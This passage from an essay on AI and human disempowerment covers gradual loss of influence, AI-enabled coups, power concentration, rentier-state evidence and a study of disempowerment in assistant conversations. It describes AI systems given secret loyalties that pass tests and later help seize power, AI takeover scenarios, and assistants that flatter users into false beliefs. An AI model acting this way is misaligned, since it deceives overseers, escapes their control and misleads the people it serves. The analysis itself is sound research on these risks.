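Other critics accept that humans may lose power relative to AI systems but doubt that this would be so bad. The European aristocracy lost much of its relative power during the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, because the whole economy grew. Perhaps humans could similarly live well on their property or on welfare payments. But the industrial economy still depended on human workers, so it had to keep producing food, housing and medicine, which aristocrats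 could also use. An economy run by and for AI systems would not need to produce these things.

### Whether institutions would adapt in time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions will change slowly enough for people to remain in control. They distinguish between what AI can do and how quickly organisations put it to use. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign them around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually for similar reasons, and more and more human work to consist of supervising it.

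Institutions can also keep people involved even when a cheaper alternative exists. Courts still use twelve-person juries, although one judge could reach a verdict faster. Moon and Boudreaux suggest similar minimum requirements for human participation in areas such as democratic government and the military. A society that adopts AI slowly has more time to write such rules and learn which ones work.

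Even if adoption is slow, people could still lose their influence if whoever replaces people with AI gains an advantage each time. This could happen over 80 years as surely as over ten. Human supervisors who approve hundreds of recommendations a day may also have little control in practice. Boudreaux worries about this in his own use of AI, so he writes down his ideas before he asks a model anything. He expects he would otherwise tend to accept whatever it gave him.

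*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people can delegate even very important decisions to AI without losing control of them, as long as they can still change the arrangement or replace the system. For example, a pension fund that lets an AI system choose its investments still has control if it can hire human managers again next month, but not if the last people who knew how to do the job retired ten years ago and every other fund relies on the same AI system. On this view, disempowerment becomes permanent only when there is no realistic way left to restore human influence.

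Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. This tests human control more directly than counting how many decisions AI systems make. A hospital, for example, could run its wards without AI advice for one weekend each year to see whether the staff can still cope, much as it already tests its backup generators.

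## Advanced AI and the concentration of control in a few hands

In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people could lose their influence without anyone in particular gaining control. Other researchers worry about nearly the opposite outcome, in which advanced AI makes it possible to control a society's future, perhaps for the first time, and very few people have that control. If they are right, it may be true that nobody controls the future today, but that is a poor reason not to worry.

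Power is already very unequal. *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the problem by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out that the three richest men together have about $1 trillion and that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1 per cent. So anyone who wants to direct the whole world still has to deal with many people who want something else.

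### Rulers who no longer need other people

In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants refused his orders, millions of workers went on strike, and he gave up within a week. In August 1991, the head of the KGB, the defence minister and other senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. They had tanks near the parliament building, but members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm it, and the coup collapsed in three days.

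Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems could do all three jobs, a leader could withstand a strike and attack parliament without any officer's agreement.

AI could also make a coup easier to coordinate. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the same side as everyone else, which is why plotters rush to the radio station to announce that they have already won. In an army of AI systems with one commander, no system would have to guess which side the others would choose.

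An elected leader could gain power in a similar way without breaking any law. A US president has legal authority over about two million civilian employees but can't review all their memos and decisions, so much of the government runs on the employees' judgment. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that these human limits constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes them. For example, a president could have AI systems compare every agency decision with the president's wishes, and could then overrule the ones that don't match.

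### Loyalty to one person

Dictators tend to appoint loyal but mediocre subordinates, because a brilliant general who can win wars is also the person best placed to mount a coup. As a result, their governments handle crises badly. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an article written with the security expert Bruce Schneier on how AI could help dictators either monitor subordinates more closely, for instance by flagging a change in a local official's spending, or replace them.

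Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. First, the leaders of an institution could openly make its AI workforce loyal to them personally. Second, somebody could build a secret loyalty into a system, so that it behaves normally in every test but later helps that person seize power. If AI systems then design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Third, a few senior people could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, break into computers and design weapons. In *AI-enabled coups*, its own summary of the work, the research organisation Forethought names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the people most likely to attempt such a coup, and says it could happen in an established democracy.

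Replacing henchmen with AI has weaknesses too, because the ruler comes to depend on the AI and on whoever builds and repairs it. Gunitsky retells a Stanisław Lem story in which a suspicious king has his ministers and family killed, then has machinery added to himself until he fills his whole capital and nobody is left to betray him. When he falls asleep, his dreams begin to conspire against him.

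Officials can also resist while they still have their jobs. China's Zero Trust system, one of Gunitsky's examples, searched for corruption by cross-referencing government records. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2019 that the system had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, but that several local governments had switched it off, apparently because it made people there uncomfortable. Automating the state would therefore be hardest for a ruler at the start, when it still requires help from people who stand to lose by it.

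### How a small lead can grow

One company or country would find it hard to overpower the others if they all had equally good AI. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. That gap matters little while progress depends mostly on human researchers, but it could matter enormously once AI does the research and each improvement speeds up the next.

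Suppose one company automates its research three months before its closest rival, and then progresses ten times as fast as before. By the time the rival has automated its research, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. If both then move at the same speed, the rival remains that far behind. The gap would shrink if improvements became harder to find as a company advanced, or if the rival copied or stole the leader's work. Cotra therefore says the outcome depends heavily on how fast AI speeds up its own development.

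If one company gained a big enough lead in AI, the state could come to depend on it. Software makers already need AI to find and fix flaws quickly, because other AI systems can now discover so many. Cotra expects auditors, police forces and armies to need AI for similar reasons. If one company's systems were far better than any others, only those same systems could protect anyone against them. If the company trained them to obey its chief executive rather than the normal chain of command, using them in government would be like filling it with foreign double agents. The company could also refuse to sell its best system and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

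Keeping several companies equally advanced could stop control from concentrating in one of them, but a closer race leaves each less time to make its systems safe, and nobody knows how to keep them level. Cotra is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would have to check that they complied.

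### Staying in power

Force alone doesn't give anyone control over the long run. Mao had plenty of force, but the Great Leap Forward still failed. Steering a civilisation also requires foreseeing what will happen and coordinating the people involved, as in the Choice Transition.

AI could help everyone forecast and coordinate, but those who already have power could benefit first and most. They could afford more AI systems to make forecasts, and they could act on a forecast by buying a threatening company or breaking up a movement before it grew. They would also have less coordinating to do, because there are fewer of them. A group of 25 people contains 300 pairs who might fall out, while a parliament of 600 contains about 180,000. A small group can still fall apart. Two of the three members of Rome's Second Triumvirate went to war with each other.

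A group that stayed together might be very hard to remove. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik found that coups had removed about two-thirds of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. AI soldiers and officials designed to be loyal would not stage a coup. AI systems could also keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after the ruler died.

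The result would be lock-in by a small group, with hardly anyone else able to change the direction it had chosen. Foreign armies have ended some dictatorships that their own subjects could not overthrow, but a group that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. No one knows whether AI systems can stay stable and loyal for centuries, and a group might find out only after it had come to depend on them.

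### An estimate of 23 per cent

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), the pseudonymous writer nonplus estimates a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that engineers solve the alignment problem.

The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes involving heads of government make up more than half of the total risk. Routes through the leader of an AI company make up only about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government can see that it is becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

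Anyone who doubts the assumptions behind the 23 per cent figure would put the overall risk lower. For example, someone might give superintelligence an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century and, if it does, give alignment a 50 per cent chance of being solved. Their estimate of the chance of ending up under such a group in this way would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 9 per cent.

Nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model, but the model's inputs are themselves more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Breaking a guess into steps can show people where they disagree, but small disagreements about each step can produce a large one about the result. In an invented example, a route requires three things to happen, with chances of 30, 50 and 40 per cent, which multiply to 6 per cent. Someone who thinks each step is ten percentage points more likely gets 12 per cent.

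No past event is similar enough to settle the probability by counting cases, but evidence about particular steps should still change the estimate. If governments proved much worse at restraining companies, and the company routes were twice as likely as nonplus thinks, the total would rise to about 31 per cent, all else equal. Signs that autocracies were falling permanently behind in AI would lower it. The breakdown may be more useful than the total because it suggests that laws aimed only at AI companies would not address most of the danger.

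### Whether anyone could stop it

Rival states have strong reasons to stop any one of them from taking over, and they might not need equally good AI to do so. An episode of Forethought's podcast, listed in its *ForeWord*, is about a possible American lead in space. Once its Starship rocket is flying, SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's capacity to launch into orbit. The country might then be able to lock its rivals out of space, and perhaps use orbital weapons to shoot down their nuclear missiles. The rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or attacks on launch sites. Avi Parrack, one of the guests, expects the United States to build this capability but hold back from using it.

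Even a successful balance of power between states would not protect people from their own rulers. If three rival blocs each had eight rulers whom nobody could remove, 24 people would rule the whole world. Competition between the blocs would force some of their choices, so they would have less control over the future than a single ruling group would, but their subjects would have no more say than under that single group.

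Governments can also stop companies if they want to, as nonplus expects. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. It followed two weeks of bad news, including OpenAI's confirmation that its agents had accessed websites of two US government bodies. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Governments can still act later, but a government that waits may come to rely on the companies it needs to restrain.

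Stopping a company can also shift the danger to the government. One commenter on Cotra's essay thinks governments are much more likely to take over AI companies, partly or completely, than to be overpowered by them. The president's staff might then decide what the most advanced systems aim for. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning shot. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The case can support worries about both unaccountable companies and unaccountable governments.

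To guard against both, Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI projects check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They also suggest that governments buy the AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. A general who wanted to seize power would then need help from several companies' systems, any of which might have been trained to refuse.

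Widely available AI could spread power instead of concentrating it. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes two scenarios, and in the more hopeful one, citizens use AI agents to check whether politicians' claims are consistent with the evidence and with the politicians' earlier statements. Checking currently takes time and expertise, so cheap AI would help ordinary people more than it would help officials, who already have staff to do it.

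But even when everyone has access to the same model, people with more chips can do more with it. A person running one copy on a laptop can catch a minister in a lie, but someone with enough chips to run a million copies can also write the minister's speeches, monitor the minister's critics and design drones. Wide access protects people best when one good answer is enough, as in fact-checking, and least when the side with more workers or weapons wins. It also depends on companies releasing their best models, which is why Cotra wants to require them to do so.

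The slow pace of institutional change also offers some protection. Armies won't hand their weapons to AI overnight, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect most organisations to take decades to adapt, which gives courts and legislatures time to respond. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article and co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, doubts that their checks will keep working automatically. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar points out that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed. A court that takes two years to hear a case may be no obstacle to a group whose AI systems can do decades of work before the hearing.

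Institutions can fail in this way without a coup. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future United States where elections continue and the candidate who offers voters the nicest benefits wins. Voters go along with this because they are getting rich, while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. This is very close to the future in premise 4, because people have lost their influence over society but can still live well.

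Hadshar also argues, more hopefully, that almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration, including most powerful people. A group of 25 leaves out nearly every billionaire, general and senator. But these people would need to recognise the threat while they could still act together. Each might also prefer to join the likely winner early, much as Singh's soldiers do, even if they would all be better off opposing him.

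### When AI does what it is told

Most of these fears assume that AI systems obey somebody. But in a discussion of the paper *Control Inversion* in *Import AI 435*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) writes that AI systems will ultimately absorb power from humans rather than grant it to them. If so, a dictator with an AI army would be making the same mistake as Lem's king, and no small group of humans would control the future for long.

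Solving alignment would remove that danger and could make the other one worse, because obedient AI is exactly what a would-be dictator needs. Suppose that AI systems take over in half of the cases where superintelligence arrives and alignment fails, and that a small group takes over in 23 per cent of the cases where alignment succeeds. To keep things simple, ignore human takeovers when alignment fails. Raising the chance of solving alignment from 50 to 90 per cent then has these effects:

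| Chance of solving alignment | AI systems take over | A small group takes over | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 11.5% | 36.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 20.7% | 25.7% |

On these numbers, solving alignment is well worth doing, although it nearly doubles the risk from a small group. The result would be different if AI takeover were already unlikely, and it also depends on whom the systems obey. Cotra proposes training models to follow the law, which would make them reliable for most purposes but useless for a coup unless someone first changed the law or the training.

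### A world nobody steers and a world steered by 25 people

The total amount of control people have doesn't show who has it. When a river floods a valley without warning, nobody controls it. If one family builds a dam, that family controls the river almost completely, but the other farmers still have no control over it.

A baker in Lyon gets up at four, sells bread until noon and has dinner with her sister on Sundays. Her days would be the same in two possible futures. In one, competition between states and companies sets the world's course and nobody steers it. In the other, 25 people steer it and have decided to leave bakers alone.

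She has no personal control over society in either case, so measuring it can't distinguish the two. She would have hardly any more if all eight billion people steered the world together with equal votes. As with the data centre votes, the difference shows up only in what people can do collectively.

If the baker cares only about her own days, as premise 3 suggests, she should consider how long they would go undisturbed in each world. A world without anyone in charge might stumble into a war or an engineered plague. If the chance of a disaster that ended her way of life were 1 per cent a year, she would face a 33 per cent risk of one over the next 40 years. The 25 might prevent such disasters but turn out to be cruel. If the chance that they were cruel were 20 per cent, and they were otherwise sure to protect her, she would be safer under them. If the yearly chance of disaster were only half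 a per cent, her 40-year risk without them would be 18 per cent, and she would be slightly safer without them.

The optimistic guess about the 25 has some merit. People who controlled a whole civilisation's resources could provide everyone else with a comfortable life while giving up very little, so even weak kindness might be enough. But people who seize power may be less kind than average, and nobody could remove them if they changed their minds. Some philosophers would add that living at their mercy is bad for the baker even if they never harm her.

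If she also cares about what happens after her, the two worlds differ even if both leave her alone for life. In the world nobody steers, her grandchildren might join with others to choose a direction, as voters in Upper Sandusky did for one small city. Once the 25 had locked in their choice, her grandchildren could do this only with the permission of the 25 or of the AI systems that enforced their wishes.

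## Whether personal agency would survive the loss of societal influence

The example of the baker in Lyon assumed that she would keep her shop and her Sundays in both futures. Premise 4 claims that advanced AI really could take away people's influence over society while leaving their control over their own lives intact. This possibility is hard to deny, and Bales's future, in which AI systems settle the galaxy and leave Earth to humans, comes close to it. But the possibility alone isn't very reassuring, because how much to fear the loss of influence depends on how likely people are to keep their personal agency without it, and for how long.

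### What individually negligible votes achieved

In 1900, about one in five children born in American cities died before age five. Scientists had recently learned that germs cause disease and that simple habits like boiling milk and washing hands could prevent it, but teaching those habits to millions of families cost money.

American women got the vote at different times in different places. Wyoming granted it in 1869, while still a territory, and 29 of the 48 states had done so in some form before the Nineteenth Amendment barred every state from denying it to women in 1920. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, Miller (2008) used these differences to study what happened to children once women could vote. Local spending on public health rose suddenly and paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent, or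 about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide, and the whole fall was in deaths from infectious diseases that better hygiene prevents.

An earlier draft, *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2006), tested whether the states that let women vote were already improving faster than the others. It found that child mortality had not been changing unusually just before the laws passed. It also found no sign that the effect differed between states that chose women's suffrage and states that had it only because of the amendment.

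If one child in five would otherwise die, cutting deaths by 8 to 15 per cent saves one in every 33 to 63 children born. A mother's own vote almost never decided an election, but she benefited because politicians suddenly had millions of women voters to worry about. In 1921, before anyone knew how women would vote, Congress funded a national health programme for mothers and babies. Miller quotes a historian who thinks Congress acted mainly for fear of being punished at the polls. Congress let the funding lapse in 1929, by which time it was clear that women did not vote as a bloc.

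The Voting Rights Act of 1965 allows a similar comparison. Seven southern states had used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from registering, and in Mississippi fewer than 8 per cent were registered. The Act banned the tests, and by 1967 more than half of Black citizens were registered in every southern state. *Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) compared counties in those seven states with counties in the four southern states that had no literacy test. Over the next decade and a half, state funding per person rose 12.4 per cent more in the average county of a former literacy-test state than in a comparison county with the same share of Black residents. A 10 per cent rise in turnout brought roughly 10 per cent more money, most of it for schools.

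The election of Black politicians can't explain the change, because they didn't win office in large numbers until about two decades later. The officials who handed out the money were mostly white, and they now had new voters to please. One weakness is that county figures can't show whether the money reached Black children in particular.

Advanced AI would take influence away from people, as some southern US states did in the late 19th century when they used poll taxes and literacy tests to take away the vote. Naidu's *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Postbellum US South* compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders. Black schools ended up with 10 to 23 per cent fewer teachers per child in states that had introduced these restrictions, while white schools saw no significant change.

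Education doesn't guarantee control over one's life, but people who can't read have fewer choices about how to live. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018) found that American children from poor backgrounds got considerably more education if women could vote while they were growing up, and many later earned more. Studies of Europe usually find that wider voting rights had much smaller effects. Still, the American results are a problem for the reassuring argument that people could lose influence over society and keep control over their own lives. These families owed part of their control over their own lives to women's influence as voters, even though no single voter among them could have noticed the effect of her own vote.

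### Governments that don't need taxpayers

In the gradual loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people could keep their votes while the state stopped needing their work. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares this with a country that depends on oil, where the government has little to gain from good schools, roads and courts. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI because oil, unlike AI, runs out and needs people to extract it. They grant that parents may always want human teachers for their children, but nobody with money would have a reason to fund the schools.

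They also suggest that the curse may be taking hold if governments come to depend on taxing AI companies the way Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its government revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent. In the average OECD country, taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in 2022.

Oil states have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and one autocrat then ruled each country for more than 40 years. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest declines in the world. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in extreme poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

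Omanis became far healthier without any say in who governed them, which seems to support premise 4, but they may have had leverage because they could join a rebellion. Eibl and Hertog argue in *From Rents to Welfare* that rulers of oil states are generous when they fear subversion, and Oman's sultan was fighting rebels in the south of the country when he began to expand public services. A ruler with an army of loyal AI systems would have less to fear from a rebellion.

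Researchers still disagree about whether oil generally makes governments less answerable. In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) reanalysed the data in which Haber and Menaldo had found no such effect. They concluded that this finding might hold for the years before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly held back democracy since about 1980. In the earlier period, foreign companies took much of the profit, but governments then nationalised the industry and got the money themselves.

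*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries past their peak year of oil production. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 had become more democratic. After 15 years, their scores on a 100-point scale of democracy had risen by about 9 points relative to the trend among oil producers, and by about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Protests grew and elections became more competitive from around the time of the peak, and government revenue began to fall a year after it. Killings and torture by state agents, which matter for personal agency as much as for politics, changed little at first but dropped sharply after about ten years.

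Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that elsewhere oil may even have helped new democracies last. Indonesia and Mexico, both major oil producers, became democracies around the end of the last century after long dictatorships.

Some governments that don't need their people's work neglect them, but others don't, so the word "curse" overstates what the comparison supports. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens 2013) offers a model in which the outcome depends on whether a country had limited its leaders' power before the money arrived. Existing limits can survive, but leaders who no longer need taxpayers have little reason to accept new ones. Norway, already a stable democracy when it found oil, now has a national fund worth more than $300,000 per person.

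The richest oil monarchies may be the closest existing example of the world in premise 4. Their citizens have little say in how the country is run, and many live comfortably. But what they are allowed to do with their lives can depend on a decree. Saudi Arabia began letting women drive in June 2018, a few weeks after arresting several women who had campaigned for that right.

### Property and law without leverage

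People who are optimistic about a future of powerful AI argue that the law could go on protecting humans even if they were weak compared with AI systems. Any individual is already far weaker than everyone else combined, they say, and the law still protects individuals. A retired teacher, for example, no longer produces anything that her country's economy depends on, but she lives on a pension and savings, and the law stops her stronger neighbours from taking her house. On this view, people could live on rents, dividends and public payments, and trade what they own for what the machines make.

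Such protection could cost very little. If AI made the world economy 1,000 times as large, giving everyone alive an income equal to today's average would take 0.1 per cent of output.

The retired teacher has more support than the argument assumes, though. She and millions of other pensioners vote. The workers who pay for her pension expect to be old one day and want the system to last until then. Police officers and judges have retired parents. If everyone retired at once and for good, there would be no younger workers expecting to retire later, and AIs might enforce the law instead of people.

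David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, compares future humans to a king who once owned everything and ended up as a figurehead. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he says a small population might have legal title to a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's economy without producing its wealth, making its decisions or even understanding it. He thinks it is unclear whether anyone would keep respecting their claim. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, makes a similar case in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025).

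The history of kings is a less gloomy precedent than Duvenaud intends. British monarchs lost nearly all their power but kept their palaces, which is roughly the position everybody would have under premise 4. Louis XVI of France and Nicholas II of Russia, however, were killed after they lost power. A king's fate depended partly on whether the people who took over found him useful, and he had little control over that.

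The economist Tyler Cowen, replying to Kulveit and colleagues, assumed that people would own AI systems and so control them. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that owners would keep control. He argues that a system acts faster and earns more when nobody has to approve its decisions, so owners who insist on approving them will lose to owners who don't. Investors would then have a strong financial reason never to use their legal right to give orders.

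Duvenaud expects the first years to go well for most people. Goods and services would get cheaper and better, and many people would enjoy something like a luxury apartment while machines did the work. The danger comes later, when the economy has doubled so many times that something basic, such as land or energy, becomes scarce. Suppose people's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year while the machine economy and the price of land grow by 10 per cent. After 50 years, people would be more than 11 times as rich, but their wealth would buy only about a tenth as much land. Somebody might also come to think it shockingly wasteful for a family to live on an acre of good land that could power millions of digital minds.

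Duvenaud also worries about politics in the meantime. If people live on public payments from a fixed budget, each group's gain is another group's loss, and the government has to decide whose way of life deserves support. People without jobs have time to block roads all day, so a government might restrict protest and movement that it can tolerate now because most citizens have to work. Duvenaud admits that he has no conclusive argument here and that humans might go on collecting a small income forever. Still, his case shows why owning shares in the machines is weaker protection than it sounds, because the value of shares depends on what courts, police and parliaments are willing to enforce, and people without influence have less say in that.

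### When people let AI decide

A person could keep her income, rights and vote and still let an AI run her life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025.

Under one definition, someone is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. The accompanying example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into judging that jobs matter more than trees, although that doesn't reflect her own values. Or she might be short of time and let it write her public comment, which then argues for something she doesn't believe.

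Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of harm. An AI model rated conversations from "none" to "severe", which meant researchers didn't have to read users' private messages. A conversation counted as severe if, for example, the assistant confirmed a delusion about a government plot, or the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

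Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases. The assistant seldom made things up. More often, it enthusiastically agreed with what the user already suspected, and the user then made a bigger claim.

Milder cases were much more common in some areas than in others. Programming made up about 40 per cent of use, and fewer than 1 per cent of those conversations had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The figure was about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent for health. This is a problem for the reassuring argument, which depends on ordinary people having control over their relationships. Some users asked for the exact wording of every message to a romantic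 interest and how many hours to wait before sending it.

Sometimes the potential for harm became actual harm. In about one conversation in 2,100, a user appeared to adopt a false belief, and in about one in 5,600, a user did something they seemed to regret. Some of these users had sent a message the assistant wrote and came back to say "it wasn't me".

Fischer and Ravizza's distinction helps to show what these users lost. The woman who stays in her home town for love, unaware that the state would never let her leave, has guidance control without regulative control. A man who sends whatever the assistant writes is in almost the opposite position, because he could easily have sent something else but his own reasons had little to do with what he sent.

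The study has limits that could make its figures too high or too low. It counted conversations, not people, so the 76,000 severe cases could come from 76,000 users or from a much smaller number who return every day. It looked at each conversation separately, so it would have missed anyone who regretted a decision but never mentioned it. The ratings are also rough. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a model that rated every conversation "mild" on the four-level scale would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Nobody has made the same measurements for friends, horoscopes or advice columns, which also tell people what they want to hear.

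Users' ratings of these conversations are harder to dismiss. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of regretting an action, but stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. The share of conversations with such potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues can't say why, since the people who leave ratings may have changed. A company that trained its assistant only on user ratings could make the problem worse while increasing customer satisfaction.

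Relying on a machine doesn't always reduce someone's control. Sharma and colleagues point out that a sailor with satellite navigation can forget how to steer by the stars without losing anything that matters to her. A lost skill matters more if people need it to judge what the machine tells them. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2024) found that students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students who had no chatbot, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers mostly prevented the drop in exam scores.

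Experienced professionals may lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent before the clinics adopted it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. But both studies suggest that the freedom to overrule a machine can lose some of its value even when people keep it.

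All of this could happen without people losing their influence over society. It is a second way for premise 4 to fail, and it seems easier to prevent than the first, because the Turkish students with the better-designed chatbot got help and kept most of their skill.

### If nobody needs help

Premise 2 also covers people's effects on others, which could shrink even if everything goes well. A donor who gives $600 for mosquito nets has about a one in ten chance of saving a life. If AI helps to wipe out malaria, the donor will lose that chance, and with it some control over whether other people live. The donor should welcome that loss, because it would be deeply wrong to let malaria continue just to preserve donors' influence.

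In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would do if technology had solved all practical problems. He distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In the shallow kind, machines do all the jobs and people fill their time with other things, as many retired people do now. In the deep kind, much of what people do outside work loses its point too. There is little reason to go to the gym if a pill makes you just as fit, or to spend an afternoon choosing a sofa if an AI system knows better than you which one you will like. A robot might even be better than parents at calming their baby.

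A machine could make better soup than a man who cooks for his mother on Sundays, notice sooner when she is ill and never have to leave early. He would be redundant if lunch were all she wanted from him, but she probably wants lunch with her son, which no machine can give her. Similarly, someone who wants forgiveness from a friend he insulted can't get it from a stranger or a computer. A request can also rule out help, as when a daughter asks her father to write his speech for her wedding himself.

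People also seem able to win esteem for a skill after machines surpass them at it. A computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and programs on ordinary phones now play better than any human. People still compete at chess and follow the human champions. They admire what a person can do, so a stronger program doesn't lessen their admiration.

This is a good reply for people who are close to each other, but it depends on what the other person wants, which AI could also change. Sharma and colleagues describe heavy users, some of whom told the assistant that only it understood them, and some of whom treated it as a spouse, with an anniversary. If the mother came to prefer an AI companion that never argues about selling the house, her son would lose most of his effect on her life without anyone taking it from him by force.

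Even if she always prefers him to an AI, he could do less for her. He would no longer be the one who notices her stroke or pays for her operation. He could still give her company and attention, and hurt her by not turning up, so he would keep a good deal of control over her happiness. His ability to help strangers would shrink more, because a stranger usually needs a bed net or medicine and doesn't mind who sends it.

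### Which parts are safest

The choices most likely to survive are those that a powerful state or AI system loses almost nothing by allowing. Decisions about whom to befriend, whether to keep a promise and what to do on a Sunday use few resources and threaten nobody. People under very harsh governments have usually kept some of these choices. Making them requires little beyond safety, enough to live on and enough confidence in one's own judgment to make everyday decisions without asking a machine.

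Choices about where to live, what to study and how many children to raise are more exposed, because they need land, money or public services that others might want for something else. The evidence from the suffrage studies and the oil states bears most directly on these choices. A child's schooling depended on whether politicians had to care about her parents. In a rich world people could keep such choices for a long time, and Duvenaud himself expects them to for a while, but they would be relying on a law or a government they could no longer do much to influence.

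Freedoms that people could use against those in power seem most at risk. A government that wants to avoid unrest has little reason to let people organise, publish what they like or travel to a protest once it no longer needs their cooperation. Losing these freedoms would directly reduce the personal agency of someone whose life is built around a union, a newspaper or a church that criticises the authorities, though many other people would hardly notice.

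Wiens's model and Norway's history suggest that protections hold best when a country sets them up before its government stops needing its people. *Position* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and urges governments to tax the use of AI while they still have a reason to. It overstates the danger by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but its advice doesn't depend on that claim. People can win a tax, a citizens' fund or a right to refuse AI decisions far more easily while politicians still need them as workers and voters.

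Even good protections would have to outlast the conditions that produced them. No country has yet had to keep its promises to people it didn't need for anything. Norway's oil fund has stayed in public hands, but under governments that Norwegians could vote out, and the country's oil industry has always needed Norwegian workers.

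## What a share in collective decisions is worth to a person whose own life is left free

Suppose some country did find protections that lasted. Everyone keeps a home, an income, their friends and all ordinary freedoms for life, and loses only the power to shape society. According to premise 3, these people would have lost very little, because control over their own lives and their effect on others is what matters to people.

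The best practical reason for wanting a vote is that it protects other things. American women's votes, for example, saved children's lives. If we assume that personal agency is safe, those things would be protected anyway. The remaining question is whether a share in collective decisions is worth anything to people who don't need it for protection.

### Why the loss might be small

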